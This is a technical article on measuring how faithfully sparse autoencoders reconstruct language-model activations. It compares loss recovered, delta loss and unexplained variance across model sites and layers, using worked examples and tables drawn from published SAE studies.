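SAEBench applies the same idea to KL divergence. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives the SAEBench KL score as 1 minus the ratio of the KL divergence after splicing to the KL divergence after zero ablation. Any problem with the ablation baseline therefore affects this score too.

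Scores can fall below 0% or above 100%, and the Gated SAE paper has examples of both. In Pythia-2.8B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, one attention SAE at layer 16 had an average of only 0.3 active latents and scored −3.5%, meaning that the model did slightly better with the activations replaced by zeros than with the SAE's output.

The opposite happened at the attention output of layer 27 in Gemma-7B. The clean loss there was 2.5426, and an SAE with an L0 of 9.7 lowered it to 2.3971, for a score of 127%. Another SAE, whose L0 rounded to 0.0, scored 121%, so most of the improvement came from a constant vector. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that mean ablation at this site also reduced the loss. They attributed this to a difference between their text and Gemma's training data.

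Mean ablation would make the score even stranger. Suppose the mean-ablated loss were 2.4291, the same as the loss with the SAE that has almost no active latents. The denominator would then be −0.1135, and the SAE that scored 127% would score −28%, because it reduced the loss by more than ablation did. The ratio is meaningful only where ablation clearly raises the loss.

### Two similar delta losses, two different scores

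Even with sensible baselines, loss recovered can differ widely between SAEs that do almost the same damage. The Gated SAE paper lists the clean, spliced and zero-ablated losses for every SAE, so both scores can be worked out. Three of the ordinary ReLU SAEs for MLP outputs in Pythia-2.8B are:

| MLP layer | L0 | Clean loss | SAE loss | Zero-ablated loss | Delta loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
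| 4 | 20.0 | 1.9698 | 1.9802 | 2.0460 | 0.0104 | 86% |
| 12 | 28.2 | 1.9698 | 1.9811 | 2.0167 | 0.0113 | 76% |
| 20 | 20.6 | 1.9698 | 1.9814 | 2.1022 | 0.0116 | 91% |

For layer 4, ablation adds 2.0460 − 1.9698 = 0.0762 to the loss, and the SAE adds 0.0104. Loss recovered is therefore 1 − 0.0104/0.0762, or 86%. For layer 12, the SAE adds nearly the same amount, 0.0113, but ablation adds only 0.0469, so loss recovered is 76%.

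Almost all of this ten-point gap comes from the baselines. Against layer 4's baseline, the layer 12 SAE would score 1 − 0.0113/0.0762, or 85%. Its extra damage therefore accounts for only about one point of the gap, and the other nine come from the model depending less on its layer 12 MLP than on its layer 4 MLP. At layer 20, the SAE does the most damage of the three but has the highest score, because ablating the MLP there adds 0.1324 to the loss.

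### The ranking of the three sites

The baselines differ far more between sites than between MLP layers. The next table lists one ordinary SAE, with L0 between 17 and 34, for each site at each of the five layers that Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested in Pythia-2.8B.

| Layer | Site | L0 | Delta loss | Loss added by zero ablation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Attention output | 24.2 | 0.0105 | 0.0662 | 84.1% |
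| 4 | MLP output | 20.0 | 0.0104 | 0.0762 | 86.4% |
| 4 | Residual stream | 28.1 | 0.1475 | 11.07 | 98.7% |
| 12 | Attention output | 24.0 | 0.0179 | 0.0432 | 58.5% |
| 12 | MLP output | 28.2 | 0.0113 | 0.0469 | 76.0% |
| 12 | Residual stream | 25.1 | 0.5323 | 8.69 | 93.9% |
| 16 | Attention output | 20.8 | 0.0097 | 0.0347 | 72.1% |
| 16 | MLP output | 22.0 | 0.0117 | 0.0400 | 70.7% |
| 16 | Residual stream | 17.1 | 0.9554 | 9.71 | 90.2% |
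| 20 | Attention output | 18.3 | 0.0071 | 0.0571 | 87.5% |
| 20 | MLP output | 20.6 | 0.0116 | 0.1324 | 91.3% |
| 20 | Residual stream | 33.4 | 0.7665 | 8.49 | 91.0% |
| 28 | Attention output | 20.6 | 0.0027 | 0.0062 | 57.2% |
| 28 | MLP output | 18.5 | 0.0146 | 0.0447 | 67.4% |
| 28 | Residual stream | 21.0 | 1.2722 | 25.90 | 95.1% |

The residual-stream SAE has the highest delta loss at every layer, at least 14 times that of either other site. It still has the best loss recovered at four of the five layers and is a close second at layer 20. The two metrics rank the three sites in exactly opposite orders at layer 28, where the residual-stream SAE's delta loss is 87 times the MLP SAE's and about 470 times the attention SAE's.

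The ranking of the attention and MLP output SAEs also depends on the metric. At layers 20 and 28, the attention SAE has the lower delta loss, but the MLP SAE has the higher loss recovered.

Most of the residual-stream SAEs had 49,152 latents, a quarter of the number at the other sites, and many of those 49,152 never fired. This may explain some of their high delta loss, so we can't tell from the table which site is hardest to reconstruct. But the difference in latents can't explain the reversal, because both scores are calculated from the same spliced losses.

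The reversal comes from the last step of the calculation. Zeroing the residual stream removes everything the model has computed so far, while zeroing one MLP or attention layer removes only that layer's contribution. Zeroing the residual stream after layer 28 gives a loss of 27.87. A model that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary would have a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8. An SAE that reduced the model to such uniform guessing would still score (27.87 − 10.8)/25.90, which is 66%. The MLP SAE at that layer has almost the same score, although it raised the loss by less than 0.015.

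### The warning about zero ablation

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on attention outputs, including one for each layer of GPT-2 small. They measured loss recovered with zero ablation to stay consistent with earlier work, but cautioned in an appendix that zero may be too harsh a baseline. They suggested that mean ablation or resample ablation, which replaces the activation with one from a different input, may be more principled.

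Second, the scores can mislead in comparisons between sites. Zeroing the residual stream should damage a model's predictions much more than zeroing one attention layer or MLP, so residual-stream SAEs should have higher scores even when splicing them in does much more damage. Kissane and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers also record the raw cross-entropy with and without the SAE.

Their main results table gives a loss recovered of 90% at layer 2 of GPT-2 small, with 16 latents active on average, and 76% at layer 8, with 20. It does not list the raw losses, so readers can't tell from the table whether the layer 8 SAE does more damage or the model depends less on attention at that layer.

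Mean ablation would address the first reservation better than the second. It would probably lower the scores, but Lieberum and colleagues note that mean-ablating the residual stream also affects the loss far more than mean-ablating a single layer. The denominator would therefore still be much larger for the residual stream than for the other two sites.

Gao and colleagues had the same objection to zero ablation and proposed a different scale, which is how much training compute a language model would need to match the spliced model's loss. Their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, recovers 98.2% of GPT-4's loss relative to zero ablation. Yet with this SAE in place, GPT-4 has the loss expected of a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. Both figures can be true because loss falls slowly as compute increases. If loss were proportional to compute to the power −0.05, for example,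 a model trained with a tenth of the compute would have a loss only 12% higher.

Because this scale has no ablation baseline, researchers can use it to compare sites within a model. But it requires a reliable curve of loss against compute for the model's family, which outside researchers often lack. It also has the other limits of cross-entropy, such as insensitivity to features that rarely affect the next token.

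### Loss recovered within one site

None of this is a reason to avoid loss recovered when the model, layer, site and evaluation text are all fixed. The ablation damage is then a constant, *D*, and

loss recovered = 1 − delta loss / *D*

Delta loss and loss recovered always rank SAEs at the same site in the same order, and their sparsity-fidelity curves have the same shape, with one upside down. Rajamanoharan and colleagues mostly used loss recovered to compare Gated SAEs with ordinary ones at the same site. For the layer 4 MLP in Pythia-2.8B, a Gated SAE did slightly less damage by either measure than the ordinary SAE in the table above, with fewer active latents. The Gated SAE had an L0 of 15.8, a delta loss of 0.0098 and a loss recovered of 87.1%, compared with 20.0, 0.0104 and 86.4% for the ordinary one.

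Loss recovered also measures how much of the layer's contribution survives, which delta loss does not. In the table of sites, the attention SAE at layer 28 has the lowest delta loss, only 0.0027. But removing the layer's output altogether raises the loss by just 0.0062 on average, so the SAE loses 43% of the layer's small contribution. The damage is negligible for someone running the model with the SAE in place, but the reconstruction is a poor basis for understanding what the layer does.

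When *D* is this small, the percentage is also sensitive to tiny changes in loss. A change of 0.0005 in the spliced loss would move this SAE's score by eight percentage points, but would move the score of the residual-stream SAE at layer 28 by only 0.002 points. The attention SAE's score is 56.5% when calculated from losses rounded to four decimals, whereas the paper reports 57.2%, presumably from unrounded losses.

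## Why equal reconstruction error can cost different amounts of loss

Squared error weights every direction in activation space equally, but the layers that read the activation are very sensitive to changes in some directions and almost insensitive to changes in others. Two reconstructions with the same FVU can therefore have very different delta losses.

*JLD* (2026) measured how uneven this sensitivity can be, though in a vision encoder (a network that turns images into vectors) rather than a language model. The 64 most sensitive directions accounted for 76.5% of the encoder's total sensitivity to small changes.

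### Expanding the loss

Let **e** = **x̂** − **x** be the reconstruction error at one token, so that splicing moves the activation from **x** to **x** + **e**. If the error is small, a second-order Taylor expansion gives the change in loss:

delta loss ≈ **g** · **e** + ½ **e**ᵀH**e**

The gradient **g** lists how fast the loss rises as each coordinate of the activation increases. The curvature matrix H describes how the gradient changes as the activation moves. Reversing the error flips the sign of the first term but leaves the second unchanged. Doubling the error doubles the first term and quadruples the second.

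Suppose an activation has two dimensions and **g** = (0.2, 0). The curvature is 4 along the first axis and 0.04 along the second, with no interaction between them. Then five possible errors have these costs:

| Error **e** | Squared error | **g** · **e** | ½ **e**ᵀH**e** | Delta loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| (−0.5, 0) | 0.25 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.183 | 0.243 |
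| (0, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| (−0.05, 0) | 0.0025 | −0.01 | 0.005 | −0.005 |

The first four errors have the same length, but the first raises the loss 120 times as much as the fourth. The fifth is a small step against the gradient, and it lowers the loss.

The gradient term tends to cancel over many tokens. If the next token were drawn at random from the clean model's predictions, the expected delta loss would be the KL divergence, which has its minimum at the clean activation. The slope at a minimum is zero, so the gradient term would average to zero and only the curvature term would remain. On real text, the gradient term cancels more completely the better the model's predictions match the text.

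*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) contains a similar expansion for steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour. Its first-order term is also zero when the model's predicted probabilities match the true frequencies of the next word.

The curvature term also depends on the direction of the error, which FVU ignores. Let C be the average of **ee**ᵀ over tokens, a matrix that describes how much error there is in each direction. The mean squared error is the trace of C, the sum of its diagonal entries. If H were the same at every token, the average curvature term would be half the trace of HC. Two SAEs with the same mean squared error can have very different traces of HC.

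### Where the approximation fails

The expansion uses only the slope and curvature at the clean activation, so it is reliable only for small errors, and SAE errors are often not small. At an FVU of 0.2, the typical error is about 45% (√0.2) of the typical distance between an activation and the mean.

Over distances like that, the loss need not be quadratic. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) described plateaus around real activations, where small changes hardly affect the output. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) reported the same pattern when SAE errors at layer 6 of GPT-2 small were scaled to various lengths. The KL divergence was nearly flat at first and then rose roughly linearly, whereas a quadratic would keep getting steeper.

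The mismatch was worse for SAEs trained to preserve the model's output. Along their error directions, the KL divergence stayed low until the perturbation reached a length of about 50, then rose sharply. For comparison, two activations at this site are about 82 apart on average. The slope and curvature at the clean activation would not have predicted this rise.

Plateaus also depend on the starting activation. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports plateaus around activations the model produces, but not around artificial ones assembled from SAE latents, even when the latents have realistic statistics.

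Splicing usually changes the activations at every token in the sequence at once, so the error vector in the expansion must concatenate the errors at all tokens, and H must include the interactions between them. Adding up single-token estimates leaves out these interactions, which attention can make large.

### SAE errors and random errors of the same length

If an SAE's errors pointed in random directions, their effect on the loss would depend only on their length and the model's average sensitivity. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, tested whether SAE errors behave this way in GPT-2 small. For each activation, Gurnee measured the distance to its SAE reconstruction, drew a random point at the same distance from the activation, and compared the effects of replacing the activation with each. The test used 16,000 sequences of 128 tokens and residual-stream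 SAEs with 32 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions.

Depending on the layer, the SAE reconstructions had 2.2 to 4.5 times the KL divergence of the random points and raised the loss two to four times as much. For SAEs on the attention output, the KL ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

Several simple explanations failed:

- Shrinkage could not account for the gap in the residual stream. Giving the clean activation the length of its reconstruction caused almost no KL divergence, and giving the reconstruction the length of the clean activation made its KL divergence slightly higher.
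- The gap did not depend on errors building up over the sequence. When Gurnee replaced the activation at a single token, the SAE's KL divergence at that token was still more than twice the random one.
- A few disastrous tokens did not drive the average, because the whole distribution of KL divergences had shifted upwards.

Individual tokens still varied a lot. Gurnee compared individual reconstructions at layer 6 with 500 random points each. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as the average random point, while others did far more. Tokens with a large gap at one layer tended to have one at other layers too. Gurnee found no obvious pattern in which tokens these were, and token frequency did not predict the gap.

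One explanation Gurnee proposed is that random points are a bad baseline. Suppose the model responds equally to a fraction *s* of the dimensions and ignores the rest. On average, only a fraction *s* of a random error's squared length lies in the dimensions that matter. By the quadratic approximation, an equally long error confined to those dimensions raises the loss 1/*s* times as much. A ratio of 2.2 requires an *s* of 45% and a ratio of 4.5 requires 22%, or about 350 and 170 of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, neither of which seems implausible.

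A commenter on the post argued that the result might count in favour of SAEs. If later layers filter out small changes in most directions, random noise has little effect, but an error along a direction the model uses can change what those layers compute. An SAE with the right directions but slightly wrong latent values would therefore look worse than noise. Gurnee replied that, if this were right, SAE errors should always be among the most damaging, but many were only average.

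Lee and Heimersheim tested the baseline directly. Heimersheim and Mendel had tried moving each activation towards another activation instead of in a random direction, but this also subtracts part of the original activation, which does a lot of damage by itself. Lee and Heimersheim instead added the difference between two unrelated activations, scaled to the length of the SAE error. This gives errors that are larger where activations vary more. They also tried random vectors with the same covariance as the activations.

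Most of the gap closed when SAE errors were compared with these baselines. At layer 6, SAEs with a range of L0 values had nearly the same KL divergence as the covariance-matched errors. Lee and Heimersheim report considerable differences between layers, which they do not explain. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) overstate the result in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* when they describe the effect as having disappeared.

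SAE errors increase loss more than random noise does, probably mainly because they lie in directions along which activations vary, and the model is more sensitive to changes in those directions. This explanation doesn't require a defect specific to SAEs. If it is right, isotropic noise, which is equally likely to point in any direction, is too mild a baseline. All these experiments used GPT-2 small, so the ratios may differ in newer models.

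### What the errors consist of

Engels and colleagues asked how much of an SAE's error can be predicted from the activation. If an SAE has no latent for a feature, the reconstruction is missing the feature's value times its direction. When the value is a linear function of the activation, so is the missing part, and a linear regression can predict it. Error that such a regression cannot predict must come from something else.

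They ran this test on Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs with about 247,000 activations, using 150,000 to fit each regression and the rest to score it. The regression explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors, depending on the SAE. They call the part of the error it predicts linear error and the remainder nonlinear error. Shrinkage was not the main reason the error was predictable. If it were, the predicted error would point in almost the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the cosine similarity was about 0.5.

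The squared length of the error was even easier to predict, with a linear function of the activation usually explaining 70% to 95% of its variance. A small SAE's error on a token also predicted a larger SAE's error on the same token, so wider and narrower SAEs mostly reconstruct the same tokens poorly.

Linear error shrank as the SAEs got wider, as one would expect if they were adding missing features. But in the middle layers of both Gemma 2 models, nonlinear error's share of the activation's variance stayed roughly constant as width increased at a fixed L0. If that holds at larger widths, widening these SAEs cannot bring their FVU below a floor. In the other layers, the share fell slightly with width, although there were too few SAEs to be sure.

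Engels and colleagues tested whether the two parts differ by training a new SAE on each. They used the errors of one SAE at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where the parts were about equally large. The new SAEs reached an FVU of 0.54 on the linear part and 0.59 on the nonlinear part. The latents of the SAE trained on the linear part also scored about five percentage points higher on an automated interpretability test. These differences are modest, but they fit the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer features that an SAE could still learn.

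Engels and colleagues kept the decoder fixed but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower search for the best latent values. Total FVU fell by 3% to 5%, but nonlinear error hardly changed. SAE reconstructions from the preceding layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error, so the origin of most of it is still unknown.

The most relevant experiment for delta loss spliced in the reconstruction plus either its linear error or its nonlinear error, and measured how much of the extra loss disappeared. Adding back each part removed roughly as much of the extra loss as the part's size would suggest, with perhaps slightly more for linear error. So the division into linear and nonlinear error gives some information about what an SAE could still learn, but it does not identify which errors raise the loss more for their size.

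*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) repeats the decomposition for Gemma 2 9B with SAEs trained only on clinical text. These SAEs left less error on that text than Gemma Scope did, and a larger share of their error was nonlinear. This suggests that some of Gemma Scope's linear error consists of specialised features that a general-purpose SAE lacked the capacity to learn.

Engels and colleagues call the unexplained variance "dark matter", but the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that researchers have used the term for several different quantities. Two percentages of dark matter therefore may not be comparable.

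### Base-model SAEs on a chat model

FVU and delta loss disagreed when Lieberum and colleagues applied SAEs trained on the base Gemma 2 9B to the instruction-tuned model. Compared with SAEs trained on the tuned model, the base-model SAEs looked worse by FVU than by delta loss.

The tuned model generated the test text, 1,024 responses, at temperature 1, sampling each word from its own predicted probabilities. Helpful and harmful changes to the predictions therefore cannot cancel out in the expected delta loss. The base-model SAEs therefore did preserve the predictions well, and their additional error must have been mostly in directions with little effect on the predictions.

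Those directions may belong to the chat-specific features that Lieberum and colleagues suspect tuning adds. They also suspect that tuning re-weights features the base model already had, and a base-model SAE can have latents for those. In the two-dimensional example, missing a new feature would be like the error (0, 0.5), which adds 0.25 to the squared error but only 0.005 to the loss.

Lieberum and colleagues offer this as speculation and did not test it. Testing it directly would mean finding the directions in which the tuned-model SAEs do better, checking whether they correspond to chat-specific features, and measuring the model's sensitivity to them. Lieberum and colleagues did check whether a difference in scale could be responsible. Rescaling the tuned model's activations to the base model's average size reduced L0 but made the sparsity-fidelity curve very slightly worse, so a simple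 mismatch in scale does not explain the result.

The tuned-model SAEs are also an imperfect standard, because Lieberum and colleagues trained them on ordinary pretraining documents wrapped in chat markers, not on real conversations. These SAEs may have missed chat-specific features too, in which case the comparison understates the problem. Training data can matter a great deal. In *Breaking the Block* (2025), a method that preserves the continuity of the training data gave an SAE for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct a KL divergence of 0.0000023, compared with 0.0007 for the better of two baselines. The method had the lowest KL divergence in 11 of 12 configurations but did worse than both baselines in one configuration for the 7B model.

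### When splicing lowers the loss

Lieberum and colleagues found that splicing a base-model SAE into an instruction-tuned model sometimes reduced the tuned model's loss on users' prompts. Their explanation is that instruction tuning rewards good responses and does not train the model to predict what users will write, so the tuned model need not be good at predicting prompts.

The model's predictions no longer match the text, so the gradient term in the expansion need not average to zero. Any error that points partly against the average gradient can then lower the loss, as (−0.05, 0) does in the example. A step of 0.05 against the gradient lowers the loss most there, and a step longer than 0.1 raises it because the curvature term outweighs the gradient term.

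A base-model SAE may be especially likely to make errors of this kind. If it leaves out what tuning added, it moves the activation back towards the one the base model would have had, and the base model learned to predict all kinds of text. This explanation would fit the result, but Lieberum and colleagues did not test it.

Vision models show the same effect. *Prisma* (2025) reports that some SAEs lowered the loss of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and that the improvement grew in later layers. The paper suggests that the SAEs may remove noise from the activations.

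A negative delta loss can be useful to someone who wants better predictions, but it does not show that an SAE is more faithful. *ScopeSAE* (2026) presents an SAE design with a negative delta loss. With 64 active latents, this design had a normalised squared error of 0.24, versus 0.13 for a TopK SAE, and a KL divergence of 495 on the paper's scale, versus 109. The paper attributes the higher squared error to removing content irrelevant to prediction, and the higher KL divergence to sharper predictions of the correct word.

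That may be right, but the SAE must also have altered something that the model uses, because removing content that has no effect on the predictions would not change the KL divergence. Its latents then describe an improved model, and a researcher studying why the original model made a mistake could find that the SAE has removed the cause.

### Reading FVU and delta loss together

SAEs that explain more variance do not always preserve the model's behaviour better. The research log *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), which has not been peer reviewed, reports that explained variance in middle layers of the residual stream can rise with model size while the SAEs preserve the model's behaviour less well. It attributes the rise to growing variance in the activations, which increases the denominator of FVU. By contrast, the SAEs in *ReSAE* (2026) explained less variance than ordinary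 ones but preserved the model's predictions better when they replaced several layers at once.

In the guide below, "low" and "high" are relative to other SAEs at the same site and layer that have similar L0 and were evaluated on the same text. If delta loss is negative, KL divergence should replace it.

| FVU | Delta loss | Likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The SAE preserves both the activation and the predictions on this text. | Content FVU, in case massive activations dominate the variance, and whether the latents are interpretable |
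| Low | High | The remaining error lies in sensitive directions, or massive activations make the FVU look too good. | Content FVU, and the damage from equally long errors with the covariance of real activations |
| High | Low | The missing content has little effect on the next token, or the model makes little use of the site. | The damage from ablating the site, and delta loss on text where the missing features should matter |
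| High | High | The SAE misses much of what later layers use. | Whether the text, scaling and excluded tokens match those used in training, then a higher L0 or a greater width |

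## Residual stream, MLP output and attention output compared

In SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, FVU is about the same for the residual stream, MLP output and attention output, but delta loss is much higher for the residual stream. The delta-loss result recurs in other model families, though a 2026 paper on the Qwen3 models seems to contradict it by ranking attention outputs last.

### Gemma 2 and Gemma 3

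Lieberum and colleagues found that residual-stream SAEs in Gemma 2 consistently had a higher delta loss than MLP and attention SAEs, while FVU was roughly comparable across the three sites. Their main comparison uses layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model, and further plots cover layers spaced roughly evenly through both models. They present the results as plots rather than tables.

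Differences in width can't explain this result, although they may have contributed in Pythia-2.8B. Gemma Scope has the same two widths at every site and layer, about 16,000 and 65,000 latents in the 2B model and about 16,000 and 131,000 in the 9B model. Gemma Scope also used the same learning rate throughout, and the activations at every site had the same average squared length during training.

SAEs with similar average error can still differ in where the errors occur. Lieberum and colleagues plotted reconstruction error by position in the text for the wider SAEs in the middle layer of the 9B model. At all three sites, the error starts close to zero and rises quickly over the first few tokens. It is almost flat after about 100 tokens for attention outputs and levels off more gradually for the residual stream. For MLP outputs, it peaks at around the tenth token and then declines slightly.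 They suggest that attention is most useful when there is a lot of earlier text, while MLPs do more local processing, such as detecting short sequences of words. A comparison on very short texts would therefore favour attention and residual-stream SAEs over MLP SAEs.

McDougall and colleagues report the same pattern for Gemma 3, but only in one sentence. The plot they cite shows only residual-stream SAEs for the 1B model, so the paper doesn't show how large the difference between sites is. The replication also isn't fully independent, because Gemma Scope 2 has the same tap points as Gemma Scope and largely the same training method. Other researchers can still check the pattern, because the release includes SAEs for all three sites at every layer of five models, with target L0s of 10 and 100.

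### Llama-3.1-8B

*Llama Scope* covers the same three sites at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with about 32,000 or 128,000 latents per SAE. Its main SAEs have about 50 active latents per token. According to the paper's text, residual-stream SAEs generally outperform the others on L0, explained variance and delta loss, which seems to be the opposite of the Gemma result.

The paper's own plots contradict this for delta loss. For the narrower SAEs, the labelled values on the delta-loss axes are:

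| Site | Lowest labelled value | Highest labelled value |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.05 | 2 |
| MLP output | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Attention output | 0.001 | 0.01 |

These are axis ranges, not exact results, but the text gives an exact value for one of the wider SAEs. Splicing it into the residual stream at layer 15 raises the loss by 0.162, more than ten times the highest labelled value for attention SAEs of the same width. Llama-3.1-8B therefore appears to follow the same pattern as Gemma 2, with by far the highest delta losses in the residual stream.

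The claim is more plausible for explained variance, where the axes cover nearly the same range at all three sites, from 0.5 or 0.6 up to 0.9. But *Llama Scope* uses the formula with no mean subtracted, so the score depends on the size of the mean at each site, and a small lead for one site could come entirely from its mean. For example, if two SAEs both have an FVU of 0.3, but the mean accounts for half of the squared norm at one site and a tenth at the other, their explained variances by this formula are 85% and 73%.

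*Llama Scope* conjectures that residual-stream SAEs do better because of cross-layer superposition, in which several layers jointly write a single feature. Each layer's output then contains only a small fraction of that feature, which may act as noise when an SAE trains on that output. In the residual stream, these fractions have already been added together. This could make sublayer outputs harder to reconstruct, but it can't explain why errors in the residual stream harm the model's predictions so much more.

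### The scale argument

Reconstruction errors do more damage in the residual stream than in MLP or attention outputs. Lieberum and colleagues conjecture that this is because the output of one MLP or attention layer is typically a small part of the stream, so even a large error in it would be a small error in the stream. An error in the stream itself would affect everything that the earlier layers have passed on.

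The argument is easiest to work out for the MLP output, because in Gemma 2 the block adds exactly this vector to the stream. Let **m** be the MLP output and **r** the residual stream just after the block has added it. Splicing in an MLP SAE replaces **m** by **m̂** and leaves the rest of the stream alone:

**r** becomes **r** + (**m̂** − **m**)

The error in the stream is therefore the same vector as the error in the MLP output. Only its relative size changes, because the residual stream has more variance than the MLP output. If *s* is the variance of **m** divided by the variance of **r**, then as a share of the stream's variance,

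squared error from the MLP SAE = FVU of the MLP SAE × *s*

squared error from the residual-stream SAE = FVU of the residual-stream SAE

Suppose, using invented numbers, that both SAEs have an FVU of 0.2 and the MLP output has 2% of the residual stream's variance.

| Replacement | Squared error as a share of the site's own variance | Squared error as a share of the stream's variance |
|---|---|---|
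| MLP SAE | 20% | 0.4% |
| Mean of the MLP output | 100% | 2% |
| Residual-stream SAE | 20% | 20% |

The residual-stream SAE's squared error is 50 times as large as the MLP SAE's, so its error vectors are about seven times as long (√50). The delta loss is also 50 times as large if the loss rises with the square of the error's length, but about seven times as large if it rises in proportion to the length. The ratio could exceed 50 if the MLP SAE's errors are short enough to stay on a plateau where they barely change the model's output.

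The residual-stream SAE would have to explain 99.6% of the variance (an FVU of 0.004) to add as little error to the stream as the MLP SAE does. Even replacing the whole MLP output with its mean, as in the second row, adds only a tenth as much squared error as the residual-stream SAE does.

A share of 2% is plausible for late layers. After the last of Gemma 2 2B's 26 blocks, the residual stream is the sum of 53 vectors: the token embedding and the attention and MLP outputs of each block. If these vectors were uncorrelated and had equal variance, each would account for 1.9% of the stream's variance. After the first block, each of the three vectors would account for a third, so the gap between the sites should widen with depth. In Pythia-2.8B, the ratio of the residual-stream SAE's delta loss to the MLP SAE's rose from 14 at layer 4 to 87 at layer 28, although latents that never fired in the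 deeper residual-stream SAEs probably contributed to the rise.

### Evidence from the Pythia models

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that a residual-stream SAE at layer 2 of Pythia-70M raised perplexity from 25 to 40, a delta loss of ln(40/25), or 0.47. Despite this large loss, the paper describes its methods as best suited to the residual stream, because they could not reliably learn a dictionary larger than the number of dimensions inside the MLP.

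*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) gives figures for attention SAEs in the same model. At layer 2, the attention SAE raised the loss by 0.05, roughly a tenth as much. The two papers used different SAEs and different evaluation settings, so the ratio is only approximate. *Sparse Feature Circuits* also contains a comparison within one set of SAEs:

| SAE in Pythia-70M | L0 | Variance explained | Delta loss | Loss recovered |
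|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 3 | 96% | 0.17 | 98% |
| Attention output, layer 0 | 128 | 92% | 0.02 | 99% |

The embedding SAE left half as much variance unexplained as the attention SAE but raised the loss about eight times as much. The scale argument predicts a difference in this direction, because at this point the embedding is the entire residual stream. The embedding SAE's much lower L0 doesn't undermine the comparison, since that SAE still reconstructed its activations better.

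The Gated SAE paper allows a stricter test of whether scale is the main cause. If it is, removing a whole MLP or attention layer could add less loss than replacing the residual stream at the same layer with a fairly good SAE's reconstruction. The next table compares the two for Pythia-2.8B. It uses other residual-stream SAEs that Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained, which have many more active latents. The last two columns give the loss added by setting the MLP or attention layer's output to zero.

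| Layer | L0 of the residual-stream SAE | Delta loss of the residual-stream SAE | Zeroing the attention output | Zeroing the MLP output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 79.1 | 0.0807 | 0.0662 | 0.0762 |
| 12 | 128.7 | 0.2014 | 0.0432 | 0.0469 |
| 16 | 94.8 | 0.3421 | 0.0347 | 0.0400 |
| 20 | 103.4 | 0.6845 | 0.0571 | 0.1324 |

At all four layers, replacing the residual stream with its SAE reconstruction raises the loss more than deleting the MLP output or the attention output does. Dead latents may explain part of this at layer 20, where only 15% of the SAE's latents ever fired. They can't explain it at layer 4, where 99% fired, though the difference there is small.

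Even a sublayer SAE that was no better than zeroing the output would therefore have had a lower delta loss than these residual-stream SAEs. So the ranking of the sites by delta loss is not evidence that residual-stream SAEs are worse at their task. Delta loss does measure how much splicing in an SAE at each site raises the model's loss, which matters to anyone who wants to run the model with an SAE in place.

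### What the argument leaves out

Scale can't be the whole explanation, because the damage an error does also depends on its direction. If a sublayer writes mostly in directions that later layers are sensitive to, an error in its output does more damage than its length suggests.

Sublayers also differ in how much the model's predictions depend on them. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) gives an extreme example from Pythia-1B, in a study of how the model uses a subject's number, singular or plural, to predict a later word that must agree with it. Replacing the MLP output at the subject's position with its mean raised the loss on the correct word by about 0.82 at layer 0 but left it essentially unchanged at layer 5. The size of the output may be part of the reason, since the residual stream contains little else at layer 0. But a rule based only on size would not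 capture any difference in how the model uses each output.

The variance share *s* can also mislead, because variances only add up when the parts are uncorrelated. Suppose an MLP cancels half of the incoming stream, so that its output is −0.5 times the incoming vector. If the incoming variance is 1, the MLP output and the resulting stream both have a variance of 0.25, so equal FVUs at the two sites mean equal errors.

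In Gemma Scope, the FVU of an attention-output SAE is measured on the joined head outputs, before W_O and an RMSNorm turn them into the vector that the block adds to the stream. The FVU of that vector can differ. Suppose the joined vector has two coordinates, each with a variance of 1, and the SAE's average squared error is 0.4. The FVU is then 0.2, however the error is split between the coordinates. If W_O triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, the total variance rises from 2 to 10, and the FVU after W_O is 0.36 if the error is all in the first coordinate and 0.04 if it is all in the second. The scale argument depends on the FVU after W_O and the RMSNorm, which Lieberum and colleagues do not report.

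These gaps affect how large a difference to expect between sites in a particular layer. They are less likely to reverse the difference where a sublayer's output is a small fraction of the residual stream, because the sublayer's errors would have to be many times more harmful, relative to their size, than errors in the stream.

### The Qwen3 result

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a different ranking, in which SAEs on attention outputs were generally the worst at preserving the model's performance. This held for both the 1.7B and 4B models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The team trained JumpReLU SAEs on the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 models and covered all three sites at every layer of these two. The SAEs for the 1.7B model have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and a target L0 of 80 or 160, while those for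 the 4B model all have about 16,000 latents and a target L0 of 80.

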